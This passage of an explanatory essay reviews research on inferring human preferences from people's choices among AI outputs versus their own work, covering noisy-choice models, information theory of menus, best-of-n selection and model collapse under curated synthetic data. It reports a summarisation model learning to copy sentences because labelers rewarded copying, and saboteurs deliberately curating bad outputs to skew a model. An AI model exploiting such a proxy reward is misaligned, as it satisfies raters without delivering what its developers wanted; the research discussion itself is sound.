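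The simulations also showed that overestimating people's skill is worse than underestimating it. If someone picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than the best available, a robot that assumes β = 1 will give that choice a probability of at most 37% under the true reward. A robot that assumes β = 10 will give it at most 0.005%, so it will wrongly treat the choice as strong evidence against the true reward. A later solver that mistakes clumsy work for skilled work could make the same error.

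Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a result that favours comparisons even when nobody acts poorly. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and track every set of weights that fits the feedback so far. The fewer sets that remain, the less ambiguous the reward is.

A flawless demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. Comparisons can show this too, and they can also rank two paths when neither is the best. With unlimited feedback, comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity about what a person wants. For example, if a resident likes timber best and always draws timber bridges, we would never learn from the drawings whether they prefer stone to steel. We could find out by asking them to choose between a stone bridge and a steel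 one.

The proof depends on generous assumptions. The teacher never makes a mistake, can answer any number of questions and can compare any two paths, even ones that start in different places. There must also be at least one ranking that demonstrations leave open. The proof depends heavily on this last assumption, which is likely to be true of most real tasks. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each one rules out many alternatives at once. Adopted outputs fall somewhere between the proof's unlimited feedback and this limit of five. They are numerous, but the people who choose them make mistakes and see only a few options at a time.

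Who picks the options also matters. In one of Larian and colleagues' simulated worlds, the main thing to learn was to stay out of the lava. The robot learned less from comparisons between random paths than from emergency stops, because two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. Nobody selects an image generator's samples to test a particular preference, so the feature a user cares about may not vary among them, as when all four of the machine's bridges lacked the bench. More choices of the same kind may not help. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward if the features vary in another environment in ways they never do in the first.

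### How strongly people want something

We can know which option someone prefers without knowing how much they prefer it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown about a reward even with infinite data of various kinds. Perfect demonstrations leave more unknown than almost any other source, because they fit every reward that makes the same actions best.

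Comparisons leave less of the reward function undetermined, and they are more informative when people make mistakes. If a town picks an arch over a beam every time, we learn only that it likes arches more. If it picks the arch 75% of the time and β is 1, we can calculate that the arch's reward is 1.1 higher. Under the choice rule, people make more mistakes when two options are close in reward, so we can infer the size of the gap from the rate of mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons would determine the whole reward function, except for events that cannot happen.

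That result requires people to compare every possible stretch of behaviour, down to single steps, with each pair compared many times. The observer must also know exactly how people make mistakes. If β is really 2, the gap between arch and beam is half as large. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, how often they make them may not reveal the gap at all. Nobody knows the right value of β for a town's residents, let alone for everyone who uses an image generator.

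The missing information doesn't matter if a system only has to repeat good behaviour in a familiar setting, because any reward that recommends that behaviour will do. It can matter when the setting changes. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment may be almost unconstrained wherever another environment works differently. So a later solver could learn from letters how to write a good one, but letters might be a poor guide to designing something nobody has made before.

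The two kinds of evidence also work well together. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that a robot that picks its own questions should collect demonstrations first and then ask for comparisons. The demonstrations give it a rough idea of the whole reward. It can then ask about whatever is still unclear, although each answer to a two-way comparison gives at most one bit of information. Training on human writing first and adopted outputs later would follow the same order, but without the careful choice of questions.

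Bıyık and colleagues add that people have to be able to tell the options apart. Suppose a car is learning its owner's preferred merging speed and has narrowed it to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would halve that range, but no passenger could tell those two speeds apart.

### Drivers who preferred a calmer car

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared how people drive with how they want to be driven. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars and rated four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

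On average, the participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. The pattern was clear on only two tasks, and it reversed on a third because several people had driven even more cautiously than the defensive car. The overall result was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test counted each person's ratings on different tasks as separate data points, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The participants could choose only among the styles offered, and may have wanted something else.

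A car that copied these people's driving would often have given them a ride they liked less than another. But lack of ability may not have been the reason, since anyone who can drive can leave a larger gap to the car in front. Basu and colleagues had expected a difference because being a passenger is unlike being a driver, and earlier research had found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. The students' driving may have been a good guide to how they like to drive. The advantage of the menu was that they were choosing how to be driven, which is what matters for an autonomous car.

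Many participants also misjudged their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest. The style they believed was theirs correlated strongly with the one they preferred (0.86) but only modestly with their real one (0.40).

This result is a problem for both views. People's behavior was a poor guide to their preferences, as the second view predicts. But someone who writes "I'm a careful driver" may be describing the ride they want more accurately than the way they drive. If so, a system could have learned that preference from their writing without offering them options. Basu and colleagues did not ask participants to write such descriptions, so the experiment does not show whether choices would have revealed more than words.

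### Labelers who rewarded copying

People can choose among finished texts without being able to write them, as long as they can judge them. OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed paid workers, known as labelers, four machine-written summaries of a post or article and asked them to pick the best. They used about 60,000 of these judgments for each type of text to train a reward model, then trained GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

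Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers liked copying so much that they also preferred the first three sentences of the original to the human summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

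The researchers told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries by the copying model to be accurate, compared with 8 of 30 by a model trained on human-written summaries. Some labelers also worked faster by treating copying as a sign that a summary was accurate. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

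The labelers didn't have to write anything, so their writing ability could not have limited their choices. Yet a system that took those choices at face value would have inferred that people want summaries made of copied sentences. Some labelers may have been happy with copied sentences, but the researchers wanted something else, which the choices did not reveal.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by training their labelers closely, answering their questions in a shared chat room and continuing to check their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Even after the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries (6.7 billion parameters) to the human ones about 65% of the time. Careless checking therefore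 doesn't fully explain the earlier preference for machine summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also provide one of the more direct comparisons between learning from writing and learning from choices. Some of their models learned the task only from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Others started with the same summaries and then learned from people's choices. Labelers preferred a choice-trained model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from human summaries.

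Stiennon and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that learns to imitate human summaries also learns to imitate the bad ones. Its training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a slightly different synonym, and people's choices add that distinction. This is much the same as the argument about arches. The comparison somewhat favors the choice-trained models, because labelers both provided the choices and judged the models. Differences in summary length also explain about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at the largest model size.

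The quality of the human alternative also matters. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), researchers hired six freelance writers to produce new summaries. People judged these broadly comparable to the model's, though the freelancers paraphrased more and the model copied more. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), however, evaluators comparing overall quality preferred the language models' summaries to human ones on all five tasks.

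In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) disputed that verdict. They asked people to rate how informative, faithful, coherent and concise each summary was, and to rank the summaries overall. People ranked the human summaries above those of five leading models 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent. Liu and colleagues think a single overall choice can reward smooth writing even when the summary leaves out important content. The two studies also used different models and texts, so the difference in how they asked the question may explain only part of the disagreement.

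They also differed over what counts as an error. In one news task, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* reported 62 invented statements in human summaries and only 5 in GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues object that checking only against the original article counts any background a writer adds as invented, even if it is true. When they checked claims against outside sources, they found human summaries slightly more accurate than the models'. A reader who has only the article can't tell true additions from invented ones.

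People choosing among machine proposals are therefore no longer limited by what they can make, but they are still limited by how well they can judge. Suppose residents of the town that chose arches six times in eight want a bridge that doesn't sway, and wrongly believe from the drawings that the arch is steadier. They would choose arches just as often as people who like arches for their own sake, so even a thousand more votes on the same drawings couldn't distinguish the two motives. Residents would have to walk across the finished bridge to discover their mistake, and a later solver might learn of it only if one of them wrote to complain.

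## How much information does one choice carry?

Even a resident with perfect judgment reveals very little by picking one of four bridges. We can use information theory to measure the information in that choice and in a page of writing.

A bit is the unit of information, equal to the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers are enough to identify one of four options, and three are enough to identify one of eight. Identifying one of K equally likely options takes log₂ K bits.

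### The most a menu allows

Picking one of K proposals conveys at most log₂ K bits, which is 2 bits for Midjourney's four images and 10 bits for 1,024 samples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Someone who knows the proposals needs only the position of the chosen one in the list to know what the person picked. A position with K possible values has an entropy, or average unpredictability, of at most log₂ K bits.

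A choice reaches this limit only if every option was equally likely to win. If everyone gave the covered bridge a 70% chance of winning and each of its three rivals a 10% chance, the vote would carry about 1.4 bits instead of 2. For this reason, Gwern estimated that a person's pick from 1,024 samples carries less than ten bits.

An adopted output can contain more of a person's input than the final pick. Gwern points out that a user's prompt may draw on private documents that later systems will see only through the output. Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* estimates how much one person put into a single Midjourney illustration. The prompt contributed at most 20 bits, and five to ten rounds of picking from four images contributed at most another 20. A reference image for the style added up to 9 bits, past ratings that had tuned Midjourney to the user's taste added 13, and edits and settings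 added 3. The total is about 65 bits, less than a third of it from picking. The figure for ratings looks too low. Choosing one item from about 9,000 carries 13 bits, but 9,000 separate ratings could carry thousands.

### How far picking the best shifts the output

A later solver usually sees only the winners. It can notice that some kinds of output are more common among them than in the proposal distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this shift. It takes the logarithm of how many times more common selection makes each output, and averages it over the outputs people select. If a person always takes the best of n independent samples, the shift is:

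KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the best of four, the shift is 0.64 nats, or about 0.92 bits. For the best of 1,024, it is 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

The formula comes from ranking everything the system could produce by how much the person likes it. If u is the share of the system's output that a given sample ranks above, then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has u below t only if all n samples do, which has probability tⁿ. Choosing the best sample therefore multiplies the frequency of outputs at level u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Among chosen samples, ln u averages −1/n, so the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

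Choosing the best of n samples shifts the distribution by less than ln n nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that one might have guessed ln n, since the choice is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Keeping only outputs from the top quarter would shift the distribution by exactly 2 bits, but the best of four random samples comes from the top quarter only 68% of the time. The shift also grows slowly with the number of samples. A person would have to choose from about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, or about 14 bits.

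The size of the shift limits how much a later solver can learn. If the menu did not depend on what the person wanted, a solver who sees only the image chosen from four can learn at most 0.92 bits, on average, about how that person ranks the system's outputs. Someone who also saw the three rejected images could learn up to 2 bits.

The formula is exact when the same output cannot come up twice, as when outputs vary continuously. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact. In the paper's example, a system has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most eliminate the worse one, so the shift never exceeds one bit, however many samples the person sees. With four samples, the shift is about 0.66 bits, while the formula gives 0.92.

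For long texts the formula is nearly exact, provided the menu is not enormous, because a system hardly ever writes the same page twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to systems with continuous outputs, such as image generators. The choice rule assumes that people sometimes pick a worse option, which shifts the distribution less than always picking the best one.

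### One page of writing

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) estimated how much information English text carries by asking people to guess passages one character at a time. In one passage, the reader guessed 79 of 102 characters correctly on the first try. Characters that are easy to predict carry little information, and Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, including spaces and punctuation, so it carries about 3,000 bits. A choice among four images carries at most two bits, so it would take at least 1,500 such choices to match the page.

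Measurements with language models roughly agree. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to measure the unpredictability of 925 Reddit stories and found 2.56 nats per token, or about one bit per character. The true figure for a page may be somewhat lower. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that web text keeps getting easier to predict even after a model has read thousands of characters.

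These totals are a poor guide to what a solver learns about people, because most of the bits in a page concern language and the world. Suppose the page is a resident's letter about the footbridge. Most of its 3,000 bits encode the writer's choice of synonyms, the name of the stream and the year it last flooded. The resident mentions wanting a bench in perhaps one sentence. A page of AI text that someone adopted also contains many bits, but nearly all came from the system that wrote it. Gwern says much the same about careless AI images, which would take many bits to store exactly although their details don't matter.

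Choices can also carry information that nobody needed. Gwern counts about 25 of the illustration's 65 bits as wasted, largely because many of the rejected or edited images were obviously malformed. Rejecting a picture with mangled hands shows a preference that almost everyone shares.

A few bits can matter a great deal if they concern the right thing. When developers train models by rewarding successful attempts at a problem, the reward may be a single yes or no at the end. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model learning from long attempts gains less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Next-token training can supply several bits per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reward training works very well despite supplying so little information.

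Mao and colleagues note that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. They also trained a model 32 separate times, rewarding its responses by coin toss, so the rewards contained no information about correct answers. Each prompt asked for the solution to a maths problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. The model started at 20.5% accuracy on real arithmetic problems, and the best run reached 68.5%. Picking that run from the 32 conveys at most 5 bits about which answers are correct, leaving aside any information that went into tuning the setup. The model must already have had much of the skill. A solver that has read a great deal about people might likewise need only a few bits to select which parts of its knowledge to use.

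### Bits about a preference

The relevant quantity is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses it to measure how much a reward function derived from people's choices reveals about the true one. That amount cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the choices, and it can be much smaller. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses mutual information to decide what a robot should ask a person next.

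Bıyık and colleagues calculate the information in an answer by taking an observer's uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew what the person wanted.

In the town where 90% of sketches show beam bridges whichever type residents prefer, suppose an observer thinks a preference for arches and a preference for beams equally likely. A resident then chooses between one arch and one beam. The observer considers either choice equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Even if the observer knew which type residents prefer, they would pick it only 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits. The choice therefore gives:

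1 − [¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4] ≈ 0.19 bits

A resident's sketch of a beam bridge gives no information about which preference is true. Each sketch carries about 0.47 bits because the observer could not be sure what the resident would draw, but none of that information is about the preference.

The 0.19-bit figure depends on how reliably residents choose. If they favoured their preferred type at odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, one choice would give 0.53 bits, and at 3 to 2 only 0.03. At 3 to 1, an observer who was already 99% sure of the residents' preference would gain less than 0.01 bits.

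A choice can be completely unpredictable and still reveal nothing about what a person wants. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers people who pay no attention to the difference between two options. Their answers may be as random as coin tosses, with one full bit of entropy, but carry no information about their preferences. Similarly, Bıyık and colleagues found that a leading method for choosing a robot's questions gave its highest score to a question whose options were all identical, because the answer was impossible to predict.

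Xing also measured the information in real comparisons, using an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Across 31,854 trials, each answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, but when someone adopts an AI output, there is normally no record of how long they hesitated. The figures for preferences could be quite different from these figures for angles.

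### When small amounts add up

Choices that each reveal little can together settle a question, but it may take many of them. Suppose people pick the better of two options only 52.5% of the time. By Xing's formula, an observer would need at least about 320 independent choices to identify the better option with 95% reliability. If people were half as attentive, the observer would need about four times as many.

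In the beam-and-arch town, eight independent choices give an average of about 0.77 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle which type residents prefer. That is less than eight times the 0.19 bits from a single choice, because later choices partly repeat what earlier ones have shown. If seven residents copy the first, all eight choices give only 0.19 bits in total.

The choices also have to concern the same preference. Residents' votes between arches and beams won't show whether they want a roof. Similarly, one pick each from a million users of an image generator could establish their average taste very precisely while revealing almost nothing about any one of them.

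On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two AI models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models and found that giving each model a single score could not explain the results. The votes contained more circular patterns, in which A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A, than chance would produce (p = 0.008). Visitors may have asked for different things or noticed different features of the replies, so the votes may pool different kinds of judgment. But the misfit was only about 0.003 bits per vote, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

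### Why a demonstration can carry more

Bıyık and colleagues regard a single comparison, which gives at most one bit, as much less informative than a demonstration. They are counting information about the reward, meaning what the person wants, so pointing out that most bits in a page of writing concern language doesn't refute them. For example, if a resident could draw any of 100 types of bridge, one sketch could give up to 6.6 bits about what they want.

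Bıyık and colleagues' robot has a formula for how likely a person with given wishes is to demonstrate each course of action. The town's observer has no such formula. If the observer knew that every resident could draw both arches and beams, each sketch would amount to a choice between the two and give the same 0.19 bits as a vote. A sketch that also showed roofs, railings and materials could then give more information than several votes. Even an observer who knows nothing about the residents' skills can learn something from the sketch with the bench, because a lack of skill may explain why someone left out an arch but not why they added a bench.

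## Can a later system recover the preference from what people adopted?

The observer who learned 0.19 bits from one vote knew that the resident had chosen between one arch and one beam. A later solver usually has only the winning designs. It can count how many there are of each kind, but the counts depend on both residents' preferences and how often the original system drew each kind, and the solver has to separate the two.

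### How people's choices shape the next model

Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when developers train a new model on outputs that people picked from an old one. The old model produces K samples independently, and a person picks one according to the choice rule. Developers then train the new model on many such picks. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the new model produces each kind of output exactly as often as people picked it, which no real model quite does. The cycle then repeats with the new model.

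Let pₜ(x) be how often the model in round t produces the output x. In the next round, the frequency is:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) = E[K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(y)))]

The sum runs over the other K − 1 samples on the menu, and E is the average over all possible sets of those samples. Without the K, the fraction is the chance that x is chosen over the others. The K is included because x could have been any of the K samples. Outputs with H above 1 become more common, and those with H below 1 become rarer.

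Suppose the town's AI system draws arches and beams equally often, and residents favour arches at odds of 3 to 1 when they see one of each. If the system offers two designs at a time, a quarter of the menus hold two arches, a quarter hold two beams, and only the remaining half let residents choose between types. Residents adopt an arch from every all-arch menu and from three in four mixed menus, so arches make up 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of adopted designs. With menus of four, only one menu in eight is all of one type, and arches make up 69.4%.

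As K grows, each menu looks more and more like the system's whole output, and the formula becomes simpler:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r) over everything the old model produces, and dividing by it makes the new frequencies add up to 1. The new model produces each output in proportion to its old frequency times the exponential of its reward. For the town, that gives 75% arches.

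Small menus limit how much a preference can show. H is always less than K, so no output can become K times as common in one round. If the system draws a cable bridge once in a thousand designs and residents choose from menus of four, cable bridges will make up less than 0.4% of adopted designs, however much residents want one. An output the system never draws, like the bridge with a bench, stays at 0%.

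### What happens after many rounds

With very large menus, each round triples the odds in favour of arches, so their share rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96.4%. With menus of two, the share rises more slowly, to 62.5%, 74.2% and 83.8%.

After t rounds with very large menus, each output's frequency is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues noticed that deliberate preference training leads to the same formula. This is how OpenAI trained its summarising models: to score highly on a learned reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If c is the size of the penalty, the training tries to maximise:

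average reward − c · KL(new model ‖ original model)

The best possible model then produces outputs in proportion to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/c). The two formulas match when c = 1/t, so one round of training on people's picks is equivalent to preference training with a penalty of 1, and ten rounds to a penalty of 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues found this surprising because developers who train on picks have neither the reward nor the rejected outputs, only the outputs people kept.

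The average of exp(r) rises every round until there is nothing left to choose between. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round adds at least

(K − 1)/K · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward any output can have. In the town, exp(r) is 3 for an arch and 1 for a beam, so it starts with an average of 2 and a variance of 1. With menus of two, the guaranteed gain in the first round is 1/6, and the actual gain is 1/4.

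The variance shrinks as the less popular outputs disappear, until the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Among those, it keeps the proportions it started with. If residents liked stone and brick arches equally but the first system drew twice as many stone ones, the last system would too, and a solver would be wrong to infer from this ratio that residents preferred stone.

The loss of variety also hides how strongly people felt. Suppose one town favours arches at 3 to 1 and another at only 3 to 2. After one round with very large menus, 75% of designs are arches in the first town and 60% in the second. After ten rounds, the figures are 99.998% and 98.3%, so a solver given 100 bridges from each town might find no beams in the first town and two in the second.

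Adding human-made data in every round prevents this collapse. If a share s of the training data consists of adopted outputs and the rest comes from a fixed reference set, the formula becomes:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · pₜ(x) · H(x)

Suppose half the data is human-made, and that half contains equal numbers of arches and beams. The model then settles at 61.8% arches with menus of two and 68.3% with very large menus, and beams never disappear. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the average of exp(r) still ends up higher than in the reference data, and that the model can move only a limited distance from that data. The limit on distance applies when adopted outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the menu size. For menus of four, the threshold is a quarter, and if adopted outputs make up a tenth, the KL divergence from the reference data is at most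 0.41 nats (about 0.58 bits).

### Aeroplanes and confident classifiers

Ferbach and colleagues tested these results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and ships. They used a classifier, a program that labels pictures, to stand in for the people. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 and retrained the model on those.

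In one experiment, the reward rose with the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds the model collapsed to producing aeroplanes, as expected from the theory. In another, the reward depended on the classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was. Some classes still grew steadily at the expense of others, because the classifier was more confident about them. When the researchers made two thirds of the training data real pictures, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose before levelling off.

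The confidence experiment shows why inferring preferences from adopted outputs is risky. A solver given only the surviving pictures could easily infer that the chooser liked certain subjects, when the chooser had been selecting for clarity. Likewise, the town might adopt more arches because the system draws them more neatly.

### One share, several explanations

These results show that preferences get into the next model. It doesn't follow that a solver can work out what the preferences were. Suppose the solver finds that 62.5% of adopted bridges are arches and somehow knows that residents always chose from menus of two. All of these towns would produce that figure:

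| Arches among the system's proposals | What residents prefer when shown one of each | Arches among adopted designs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Arches, at 31 to 1 | 62.5% |
| 50% | Arches, at 3 to 1 | 62.5% |
| 62.5% | Neither | 62.5% |
| 75% | Beams, at 5 to 1 | 62.5% |

If arches make up any share of the proposals between about 39% and 79%, some preference will bring the adopted share to 62.5%. More bridges from the same town don't help identify the preference, because every row predicts the same data. A system can simply copy the 62.5% if it only has to draw more bridges for this town, but it needs to know which row is true if it has to judge a new kind of arch bridge for the town.

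If the solver does know the proposal distribution, it can work backwards. With very large menus, the simplified formula gives:

r(x) = ln(share of x among adopted outputs / share of x among proposals) + a constant

If arches make up 50% of proposals and 75% of adopted designs, and beams make up the rest, the first term is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 for arches and ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69 for beams. The difference is about 1.1, which is the reward gap that corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 in favor of arches.

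The solver also needs the menu size and the number of selection rounds so far. A rise from 50% to 62.5% implies odds of 3 to 1 if residents chose from two designs, about 2 to 1 if they chose from four, and 5 to 3 if they chose from a huge number. The number of rounds matters because three rounds at 3 to 1 have the same effect as one round at 27 to 1. Without these details, the solver can still work out the order of preference. Wei and colleagues prove that, for menus of any size, an output with a higher reward gets a larger boost. So if arches are more common among the winners than among the proposals, residents prefer arches.

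An observer interpreting the residents' own sketches needed to know how many people could draw an arch. Here, the solver needs to know how often a machine draws one. That is usually easier to find out, because anyone with access to the machine can give it the same request a thousand times and count the arches, which nobody can do with a town. Menus therefore keep some of their advantage over people's own work, but only if the solver can run the old system or has a good record of its output.

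If the records include the whole menu, the solver can recover the preference without knowing the proposal distribution or the number of earlier rounds. It can use only the menus that contain both arches and beams. When a menu has one of each, a town that prefers arches 3 to 1 chooses the arch 75% of the time, however often the system proposes arches.

### What Midjourney's public record contains

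JourneyDB, a dataset of enlarged Midjourney images, comes closer to meeting these conditions than most public data. It contains 4,429,295 images, each with the prompt that produced it. *JourneyDB* (2023) explains that the images and prompts were downloaded from Midjourney's public channel on the chat service Discord.

For each image in this dataset, a solver has the user's prompt, the name of the company whose system made the image, and the size of the menu, which was four images. If it could run the same version of Midjourney on the same prompts, it could estimate what the system usually draws and compare that with what users enlarged. The dataset's test material also includes images from 22 other generators. The researchers produced those images themselves, so a solver that treated them as adopted outputs would be misled.

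Another Midjourney dataset keeps more of what users didn't select. McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) collected over 500,000 prompts from Midjourney's public Discord channels, each with a time, an image link and a user number. They also published a separate set of prompts whose images users had chosen to enlarge. A solver could compare the two sets to see which requests produced something a user wanted to keep. It could also use the user numbers to study one person's choices over time instead of averaging over everyone.

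Ferbach and colleagues point out that the people choosing may not be typical. According to the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, its raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and Ferbach and colleagues think JourneyDB, a similar dataset, probably has the same bias. Models can spread these tastes further. Researchers trained a reward model on the Simulacra ratings and used it to select images for another large dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, so some of the AI images in LAION-Aesthetics reflect the model's prediction of those raters' tastes.

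### When the choices come from more than one group

The calculations so far assume that everyone in town wants the same thing. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied two groups with different rewards. One group makes a share q of the choices and the other makes the rest. If each group's favourites do badly with the other group, the model settles into a mixture instead of collapsing to a single kind of output, and the share of the first group's favourites approaches q.

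Suppose timber enthusiasts make 70% of the choices and stone enthusiasts make 30%. After many rounds, about 70% of the designs will be timber, whether the enthusiasts are keen on their material or obsessed with it. The share then reflects how many choices each group made, and we can infer little from it about how strongly anyone felt. If a group's choices also help the other group's favourites, the final share can differ from 70%. Falahati and colleagues measure this leakage with a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1 in both directions, timber's final share could be between about 67% and 78%.

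The result can also help a solver distinguish a mild shared preference from divided tastes. If everyone mildly preferred timber and developers added no human-made data, timber would eventually take over completely. A stable 70% therefore suggests that tastes are divided. But human-made data can also keep a mixture stable, so the solver would have to know that developers hadn't added any.

Some people may choose dishonestly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) considered a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. The damage may last if the false preferences correlate negatively with the real ones, but if they correlate positively, the model still moves towards what honest users want. In simulations with small images, a well-targeted campaign pushed a model towards the classes that users liked least. Random errors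 did less harm.

Suppose a fifth of the votes in the town come from saboteurs who favour beams at 3 to 1. With very large menus, arches would make up 65% of adopted designs instead of 75%. A solver given full information about the proposals but none about the sabotage would estimate that residents favour arches at about 1.9 to 1. Wei and Zhang found that adding real data didn't repair the damage. It moved the model towards the real pictures, which is different from moving it towards what users prefer.

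### Models that train on each other's outputs

Models trained on the public web also learn from outputs that people picked from other models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) trained two image models on real CIFAR-10 pictures and on selected outputs from both models. One model's simulated users liked warm colours, and the other's liked cool colours.

In each round, half of each model's training data was real and half was selected. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected pictures per round, which raised its selected share to 60%. This made the model's pictures suit its users better if at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above that share, many of the extra pictures came from a model that had learned the opposite taste, and adding them made the warm model's pictures suit its users less well.

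A solver that treated all of the warm model's training data as evidence of what its users like would mix up the tastes of two groups of people. To avoid this, it would need to know which system proposed each output and whose users picked it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models stabilize if enough of their training data is real, and that the effect of synthetic data on how well the models suit their users is then at most proportional to its share of the data. As in the other studies in this line of work, a formula made the choices in the experiment, so the results don't show how often real users of different systems have opposing tastes.

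A model can also have a preference that a particular test doesn't detect. Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, then had each learn only from the other's data. Each model's score hardly changed on its own task but improved on the other model's kind of text.

### When exposure changes what people like

The preference itself may change. If users' tastes drift towards what the system produces, as Wei and colleagues assume, and there is no human-made data, any possible output can be a stable final state, in which the model produces only that output and users have come to like it best. The starting point determines which output this is. If the model ends up making only pictures of aeroplanes, a later system would correctly infer that users love aeroplanes, but it couldn't tell from the pictures whether they had wanted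 them before the earlier system started making them.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, users began with a taste for aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a taste for cats, cats came to dominate instead. But the experiment is weak evidence that exposure matters. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and users had a clear favourite from the start, so most of the rise would probably have happened even if tastes had stayed fixed.

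When 90% of each training batch consisted of real pictures, evenly divided among the ten classes, the model's output stayed close to even. The run that began with aeroplane lovers and the run that began with cat lovers produced similar output, so a solver looking only at that output could hardly tell the opposite preferences apart.

The same dilution would affect a solver that can't distinguish adopted designs from human-made ones. Suppose a tenth of the bridges in its data are adopted designs, 75% of them arches, and the rest are human-made, half of them arches. Then 52.5% of all the bridges are arches. To measure the preference clearly, the solver has to identify which designs were adopted.

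### Can a solver tell which texts are adopted outputs?

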